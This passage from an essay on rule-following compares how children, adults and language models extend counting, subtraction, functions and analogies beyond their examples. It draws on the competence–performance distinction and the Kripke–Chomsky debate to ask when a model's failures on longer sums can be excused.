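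The limits also appear in simpler tasks. In *Unpacking Number Word Comprehension in Early Childhood*, children pointed to the number that an experimenter named. They were right 75 per cent of the time for numbers within their own counting range and 43 per cent for numbers above it. A child who answers correctly up to four and guesses at five hasn't necessarily learned a rule that stops at four. She may still learn the general rule, since a test at one age shows only what she can do at that age.

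### Number words that nobody has taught

Languages differ in how clearly their number words show a rule. In Cantonese, the word for 25 combines the words for two, ten and five. English has irregular words such as "twelve" and "fifty", though a child who has heard "twenty" can still form "twenty-one" to "twenty-nine". *Do children use language structure to discover the recursive rules of counting?* (Schneider, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) compared 328 children aged three and a half to six and a half.

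| | Cantonese | English (US) | Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 118 | 111 | 99 |
| Average count before the first error | 73 | 41 | 27 |
| Average count with prompts | 94 | 61 | 44 |
| Able to count two decades past an error | 51% | 38% | 26% |

A prompt could be "Actually, what comes after 29 is 30." This would help little if a child had memorised the list as a chant, but a child who knew how to combine tens and units could continue to 39. In all three languages, children who did well on measures of this kind also did better on the unit task, which used starting numbers up to 271. Slovenian children counted less far than English-speaking children although Slovenian number words are more regular, so regularity is not the whole explanation. Slovenian children also hear less counting before they start school.

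These correlations don't show that learning the number words causes children to understand that every number has a successor. Children who count further may also have had more help with sums. *What counts?* tested 136 children aged three and a half to six and found that success on the unit task was related to both knowledge of counting rules and practice with facts such as "5 + 1". Even children who knew well that one more object means the next number word had trouble when the same question was posed as a sum, so a child can extend a rule to large numbers in one form and fail to apply it in another.

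Sullivan, Alvarez and colleagues (2025) invented number words for *Do Preschoolers Use Rules to Represent Their Count List?* so that children could not answer from memory. They told 86 children aged 3 to 6 that people count "eighteen, nineteen, blicky" in the Blicky language, and asked what comes after "blicky-seven". In a second language, "mobi" came after "nine". More than half of the children could not count to 20 in English without a mistake, and fewer than one in ten could count to 100.

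They gave the right next number 42.5 per cent of the time with the invented words and 47.1 per cent of the time in English, a difference that chance could explain. Nobody had taught them "blicky-eight", so they must have been extending a pattern. But 18 of the 86 children never gave a right answer with the invented words, compared with 4 of 84 in English. How far a child could count, with prompts, also mattered:

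| | English words | Invented words |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers within the child's counting range | 77.5% | 58.0% |
| Numbers beyond it | 30.4% | 26.6% |

These children needed only a simple rule. After hearing "blicky-seven", a child could repeat "blicky" and move from "seven" to "eight". Most struggled when the experimenter said only "blicky", because they no longer had an example of how to attach a unit. The researchers did not score answers after "blicky-nine", where the next number would need a new word for the tens that the children had no way of knowing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that preschoolers can reuse the units with a new word, but it does not show whether they know that the list continues for ever. Sullivan and colleagues note that other work has found that children who count further are also more likely to say that numbers never end.

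### Subtraction rules that work on easy problems

Schoolchildren's written arithmetic gives real examples of alternative rules. In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978), John Seely Brown and Richard Burton analysed the subtraction tests of more than a thousand pupils. Many wrong answers that looked careless came from a definite procedure that the pupil carried out correctly. Brown and Burton called these procedures bugs, after faults in computer programs. The table gives three bugs from their work and from later research by Kurt VanLehn.

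| Pupil's procedure | Agrees with the taught method | Example | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the smaller digit from the larger in every column | when no column needs borrowing | 253 − 118 = 145 | 135 |
| When borrowing from a 0, change it to 9 and borrow no further | when the pupil never has to borrow from a 0 | 103 − 45 = 158 | 58 |
| Always borrow from the leftmost column | on numbers of up to two digits | 365 − 109 = 166 | 256 |

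VanLehn traced the third bug to the order of lessons. If a teacher introduces borrowing with two-digit numbers, the column next to the units is also the leftmost column. "Borrow from the next column" and "borrow from the leftmost column" then give the same answer to every problem in the lesson, and some pupils learn the second rule. The two rules can give different answers on three-digit problems. A network trained on sums up to a fixed length is in much the same situation, except that a teacher who sees the answer 166 can show the pupil what to do with the middle column.

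Bugs can also arise without ambiguous examples. Brown and VanLehn proposed in 1980 that a pupil who meets a case she was never taught, such as borrowing from 0, gets stuck and improvises, perhaps by skipping the step or borrowing from another column. VanLehn later found that pupils often switched from one bug to another between two tests, and sometimes during a single test. There may be no fact about which function such a pupil had learned for problems with a 0, because she had not settled on one.

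Some pupils consistently use the same faulty procedure for subtraction, much like Smith, the hypothetical person whose consistent failure to carry is a problem for Warren's theory of meaning. Teachers still say that such a pupil is subtracting wrongly, partly because she accepts correction and partly because she means to do what the class is doing.

### Continuing a line or a curve

Experiments on function learning remove most of the support that teachers and number words provide. The experimenter shows a value of one quantity, often as the length of a bar, and the learner estimates a second quantity and then sees the right answer. *Preschool Children's Learning and Generalization of Continuous Causal Functions* reports that four- and five-year-olds can learn rising straight lines and step functions this way from a few examples. A step function stays at one level and then jumps to another,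 so young children can learn a rule with a threshold when the examples show the jump.

In *Extrapolation: The Sine Qua Non for Abstraction in Function Learning* (1997), Edward DeLosh, Jerome Busemeyer and Mark McDaniel trained adults on values from the middle of a scale and then tested them towards both ends. Some learned a straight line and others a curve. Outside the training range, people's answers continued in the direction of the examples, accurately for the straight line but less so for the curves, where their answers bent too little. If people had only recalled the most similar example, their answers would have levelled off. DeLosh and colleagues explained the results with a model that stores individual examples and extrapolates in a straight line from the nearest ones.

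Later experiments also found a strong preference for straight lines. In *Iterated Learning: Intergenerational Knowledge Transmission Reveals Inductive Biases* (2007), Michael Kalish, Thomas Griffiths and Stephan Lewandowsky used each person's answers as the examples for the next person. Most chains soon settled on a rising straight line, even when the first person had learned a falling line, a curve or random pairs. Small distortions in the same direction added up from one learner to the next until little remained of the original function.

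People can also learn less regular continuations. Bott and Heit (2004) found that some learners continued a function that rose and fell repeatedly. Kalish, Lewandowsky and Kruschke (2004) described learners who split one function into several straight pieces and used different pieces in different circumstances. Examples can therefore overcome people's bias toward one simple line.

The people who continued a curve as a straight line did not make a mistake in following a rule, because nobody had told them the rule and the examples fitted both the curve and the line. The experiments measure people's inductive bias, as two-rule experiments do for networks. They are weaker evidence of how someone extends addition, which she has learned in words, with a written method and a teacher to correct her. Someone told to square each number would not have to guess how the curve continues, though she might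 still miscalculate.

### Errors in long calculations

Adults who know a method well still make mistakes with it. In *The Role of Short-Term Working Memory in Mental Arithmetic* (1978), Graham Hitch had people add multi-digit numbers in their heads. The longer they had to hold parts of the problem or partial results before using them, the more they forgot. Longer sums require people to remember more for longer, so accuracy falls with length even if they use the same method throughout.

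Writing the numbers down helps with memory but doesn't remove the errors. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, estimated that power-station staff would get about 3 in 100 simple calculations wrong even when they looked over their work, unless they redid the whole calculation on another sheet of paper. At that rate, if errors are independent, someone would complete 50 calculations without a mistake only about 22 per cent of the time. The 3 in 100 figure is a rough estimate for engineers, not the result of a controlled experiment.

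A person can find most slips by doing the calculation again, because people seldom make the same slip twice. Repeating the calculation doesn't reveal a bug, which gives the same wrong answer each time. To find a bug, the person has to use a different method or compare answers with someone else.

William Shanks spent years calculating π by hand and published 707 decimal places in 1873, but only the first 527 were right. Nobody noticed the error until the 1940s, when D. F. Ferguson calculated π with a different formula and got different digits from the 528th place onwards. Shanks's digits also fit a rule that matches π for 527 places and then differs, but mathematicians concluded that he had made a mistake.

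## Judging people and models by the same standard

Mathematicians blamed Shanks's wrong digits of π on his performance, not his competence, because they had good reason to think he knew how to calculate π. Similarly, a person who cannot add two 30-digit numbers in her head still knows addition, since she would get the answer with pencil, paper and enough time. A network that fails at 30 digits may have learned a method that works at that length but failed to carry it out, or it may never have learned one.

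Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance into linguistics in 1965. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" or get lost in a sentence with several nested clauses. They know how English works but make these mistakes because of limited memory or attention. An English speaker who can't follow a conversation in Mandarin, by contrast, doesn't know the language.

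### Chomsky's reply to Kripke

Kripke thought it circular to answer the error problem by saying that the speaker's competence is addition and her wrong sums belong to performance. He argued that we can tell which of her answers are mistakes only if we already know which rule she is following. He added that linguists would have to rethink the notion of competence if Wittgenstein was right.

Chomsky considered this the most interesting general criticism of his programme and answered it in a chapter of *Knowledge of Language* (1986). *Chomsky and Wittgenstein on Linguistic Competence* (McNally and McNally, 2012) sets out his position that a speaker's competence is a state of her language faculty, the part of the mind that handles language, and that a description of that state implies nothing about what she ought to say. In his view, visitors who say "he went to symphony" are following the rule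 of their own dialect, and the question of correctness doesn't arise. A Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth could follow rules too. Chomsky also thought that scientists could work out the program of a computer that had fallen from the sky by studying its inputs and outputs, whereas Kripke held that such a machine has a definite program only relative to somebody's purposes.

Scholz, in *'Kriptenstein's' Skeptical Paradox and Chomsky's Reply*, objects that Chomsky cannot give up correctness and keep his distinction between competence and performance. A child whose internal rule forms every past tense with "-ed" speaks correctly by that rule when she says "sleeped". If her competence set no standard of correctness, nothing she said could count as a performance error. McNally and McNally imagine a man who has always put verbs before their objects but suddenly says "I the book to John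 gave" and insists that he is going on as before. Everything he said earlier fits both English word order and an order that changes when he talks about books.

Cain (2005), in *Confronting Philosophical Objections to Chomskyan Linguistics*, defends Chomsky but agrees that Chomsky responded more to Kripke's appeal to the community than to the sceptical argument. Cain tries to ground rules in the causal workings of the language faculty. He assumes that people know what their words mean, on the grounds that scepticism about this is a problem for everyone.

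The distinction therefore doesn't refute the sceptic, but scientists can still use it if they can test the excuses it allows. Scholz illustrates the problem with untestable excuses using an early theory, which predicted that people need more time to understand a sentence the more grammatical operations it involves, so passive sentences should take longer than active ones. When later experiments found no such pattern, some researchers kept the grammar and proposed that listeners use shortcuts. Scholz points out that if researchers may assume any shortcut, almost any grammar will fit the same listeners. Similarly, if researchers may blame every wrong sum on memory or attention, they can claim that any network is adding.

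### When a model deserves the excuse

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence without mentioning knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They describe three ways in which a competent model can fail:

- The test may demand an extra skill. Language models often did better when researchers compared the probabilities of "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when researchers asked them which sentence was better English.
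- The model may have too little room to compute. Some models fail a problem when they must answer at once and solve it when they can write out their working.
- Another mechanism may interfere, as memorised answers did in the networks of Nanda and colleagues after most of the addition circuit had formed.

On their view, a failure is excusable if its cause lies outside the parts of the system that explain its successes. This is hard to apply to addition, because a network that pairs the wrong digits has failed at one of the steps of adding by columns. A tester can look for several more practical signs:

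| What to check | Sign of an excusable limit | Sign of a learned limit | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer sums | Falls gradually | Collapses just beyond the training range | Exact match makes a decline look steeper |
| Retraining on a longer range | The limit stays where it was | The limit moves with the range | Longer examples may also improve the method |
| Room for written working | Accuracy recovers | Little changes | The aid may supply part of the rule |
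| Single steps | Right in every column, including new ones | Right only in practised columns | Written steps may not have produced the answer |
| The model's own mistakes | It notices and repairs them | It repeats them when it checks | A tester's question may give the mistake away |

Barman and colleagues' experiments with unaided Llama-3.2-1B show how to apply the first sign. The model got 94.44 per cent of sums right within its 15-digit range. If those sums had eight digits on average and the model made independent slips at a constant rate per column, it should have got about 89 per cent of 17-digit sums right, since 0.9444 to the power 17/8 is 0.89. It got only 0.10 per cent right at 16 and 17 digits, so occasional slips cannot explain the drop.

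A gradual decline in accuracy can also hide a learned limit, as it would in a model that checks only the next column for a carry. If the tester sorts the sums by how far a carry has to travel, accuracy should drop suddenly once the carry comes from beyond that column.

Firestone reports a similar reversal in vision. People could recognise an aeroplane in a cropped picture until the crop reached a critical size, at which point they suddenly failed, while image-recognition networks declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops by testing people. When another team chose crops by testing networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

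Aids also need to be compared carefully, because some supply part of the method. Paper stores results that a person has worked out herself, whereas Barman and colleagues' column decoder gives a network the matching digits. Improvement with blank space for working, which Llama-3.1-8B showed on short lists of instructions, is therefore better evidence of competence than improvement with such a decoder. There is less reason to excuse the errors of a model that, like Shintani's network, cannot repeat its single-column steps in a new column.

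### Making the comparison fair

Psychologists who compare different kinds of minds have long had to distinguish a lack of knowledge from an inability to show it. Firestone gives the example of babies, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. He also cites a chimpanzee called Nim, whom researchers taught sign language in case only his vocal tract prevented him from talking. Nim learned some signs but never the grammar, which is good evidence that his capacity for language really did differ from a child's.

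Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines similarly fair:

- Give machines human limits. When researchers put a model of the human retina in front of image-recognition networks, the changes needed to make the networks call a cat a dog also made it look like a dog to people who saw it briefly.
- Give people a machine's limits. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the networks more often than chance.
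- Adapt the task to each, as with the cropped pictures.

For addition, the second method would mean asking people to give the digits of a long sum from left to right, without time to work it out. This is the right comparison for a model that must answer immediately, but a model that can write out its reasoning is more like a person with paper. Some differences between people and models remain even under matched conditions. Nine image-recognition networks stayed at or near chance when trained to judge whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial, and Firestone found no unfair condition that could explain the networks' failure.

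Comparisons between people and models can give a different result when both are prepared for the task. Millière and Rathkopf describe a study in which people outperformed language models at making verbs agree with their subjects in sentences with nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models were given only the sentences. Andrew Lampinen (2023) added a few examples to the prompt to match the people's preparation. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

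The examples may have taught the models the rule, but the people's training could have done the same for them. This possibility matters more when testing extrapolation, where the examples should stay within the training range so that they explain the task without showing how to continue beyond it.

It can also be unclear which skills belong to the competence under test. Some researchers found that language models did worse on letter-string analogies when the alphabet was in a new order, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to draw analogies. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the new order required the models to count positions, which they did badly without tools. People must also keep track of positions, as Millière and Rathkopf point out, but they can look back at the alphabet. Counting is arguably separate from seeing an analogy, but it is harder to say that lining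 up columns is separate from adding.

Human performance deserves the same scrutiny as the model's. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", Cameron Buckner's name for scoring other systems against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect grammar from a model while ignoring people's mistakes. A tester can count or discount performance errors, as long as they treat people and models alike.

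Millière and Rathkopf also warn against rejecting a model's method merely because people use a different one. A model that has only memorised a table of sums is not competent at addition, but a general method could be very different from carrying digits. So the use of circles in Llama's addition module is not a reason to reject it, although the limited range of those circles may be.

### People and models on the same tasks

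Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, gave language models a task that earlier researchers had given to people. The learner sees up to five objects at a time, which differ in size, colour and shape, and says which ones are "wudsy". After each set, the learner finds out the right answers. There were 112 rules, with 25 sets and about 22 people for each. In 34 of the rules, only the object's own features mattered, as in "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 rules needed more logic and typically involved other objects, as in "the same shape as a yellow object". The models read descriptions instead of seeing pictures. The table gives accuracy on the last quarter of the objects:

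| Learner | The object's own features | Rules that need more logic |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 95.3% | 75.4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 91.6% | 74.0% |

The best models scored close to people, but the scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because even GPT-2, a much weaker model that could read only 14 sets, scored 70.9 per cent on those rules. People scored 75.3 per cent after 14 sets.

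Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule before labelling each set. For rules about an object's own features, its labels followed the stated rule 96.3 per cent of the time, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one in only 44.1 per cent of cases. When the true rule was "blue or small", for example, its final rule was "small triangle or rectangle". A Bayesian model that started with logical operators found an equivalent rule in 82.4 per cent of cases. There are no such figures for people, because the earlier researchers found people's descriptions much vaguer than the rules they seemed to be applying. A standard that requires the learner to state the rule might therefore exclude many of the people too.

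Loo and colleagues counted a stated rule as "equivalent" if it fitted every object seen so far, so even an equivalent rule could be a version of quus that differs on unseen objects. Three sizes, three colours and three shapes make 27 kinds of object, and about 72 random draws will on average miss one or two of them. The test sets also came from the same range as the examples, so the study provides little evidence about extrapolation.

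In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues tested whether people and models could transfer a rule to unfamiliar material. They compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models from 2024, running each model 55 times on varied versions of the problems. In one problem, "a b" changes to "a c", and the solver must change "g h" in the same way, to "g i". The same problems then appeared in the Greek alphabet and in an invented list of symbols, where `* @` changes to `* %`.

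| Solver | Latin letters | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o scored much higher than the children on familiar letters but lower on symbols, a pattern that a single overall score would not show. The children made many mistakes, but about as many in every alphabet, which suggests that their rule did not depend on the letters.

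When Stevenson and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 directly for the next or previous item in a list, it did about equally well in all three alphabets. It could do the separate steps but often failed to use them in an analogy. But they limited the models to ten tokens per answer, which left no room to write out their reasoning, while the children could think for as long as they liked. The results may not hold for current models that reason before answering.

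### The same standard, with limits on both sides

One view is that people and models face the same test and each passes it only up to a limit. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following*, a post on a university blog, supports this with the example of a school exam. A nine-year-old who multiplies four-digit numbers perfectly passes, and nobody asks her to multiply a six-digit number by an eight-digit one. OpenAI's o1-mini also multiplied four-digit numbers perfectly, but got only 69.2 per cent of the larger products right. It seems unfair to hold that score against the model when the child was never given such problems.

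Teachers trust the child because they know what other children who passed went on to do. Millière and Rathkopf note that experiments on people rely on many such background assumptions, which may not hold for language models. A tester therefore needs more evidence about a new model before drawing the same conclusion, even though the standard is the same. The assumptions can fail for children too, as the pupils with subtraction bugs show.

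The same standard can lead to different verdicts on people and models. People who can add 15-digit numbers on paper can also add 17-digit ones, but unaided Llama-3.2-1B could not. Millière and Buckner describe evidence against some sceptics' broader claim that language models only interpolate, meaning that they succeed only on inputs similar to their training examples. Models trained only on text in which subjects and verbs were adjacent still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences where many words separated the two.

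### The same standard, met through correction and aids

According to a second answer, people meet the shared standard only because they check their work and use paper, and models would have to do the same. This fits the evidence on how people do long calculations. It also makes people and current models less different than they first appear, since models also do much better when they can reason before answering or run code.

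People and models often still differ in who arranges the help. A person who notices that she is losing track of the carries picks up a pencil, whereas engineers arranged the help in advance for the million-move Tower of Hanoi system. A fair test would therefore make an aid available to both the person and the model without telling either to use it.

However, self-correction can't determine which rule someone is following. A speaker who follows quus and carelessly answers 125 to 68 + 57 would change her answer to 5 when she checked it. Her correction is evidence that she is following some rule and has slipped, but to learn which rule, we need to see what she changes her answer to, and we can't see that for sums that nobody has done.

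### A different kind of standard

The third answer is that people are answerable to reasons and to a shared practice, while a model only receives a score. It relies on several traits that people normally have:

| Trait | Whether current models show it |
|---|---|
| Giving a reason for an answer | Yes, but the reason may not match the method used |
| Withdrawing an answer after an objection | Often |
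| Noticing a mistake without a prompt | Often, in models that write out their reasoning |
| Retaining a correction | Within a conversation, but usually not in the parameters |
| Taking responsibility for an answer | No, people hold the company responsible |
| Seeing from one's own point of view that an answer is right | Nobody has an agreed test |

Two of the traits that models lack, remembering corrections and being held responsible, don't seem necessary for following a rule. A bookkeeper who forgot every new correction within minutes because of an injury would still know how to add. A young child also knows how to add, although nobody holds her responsible for the household accounts.

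From the follower's own point of view, much of the supposed difference between people and models disappears if Chomsky is right that a speaker's competence involves no "ought". Scholz objects and restores a standard of correctness, but she locates it in the speaker's internal rules, which a network might also have. Neither account requires the follower to belong to a community.

Kripke's account involves a community, but he allowed that the community can say Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows a rule if he passes the tests it applies to its own members. Chomsky took this to mean that we count Crusoe as a person because he shares our human nature. A defender of the third answer has to choose between these two grounds. If passing the tests is enough, a model could pass them too, but if the follower must also be human, no result with longer sums could count in a model's favour.
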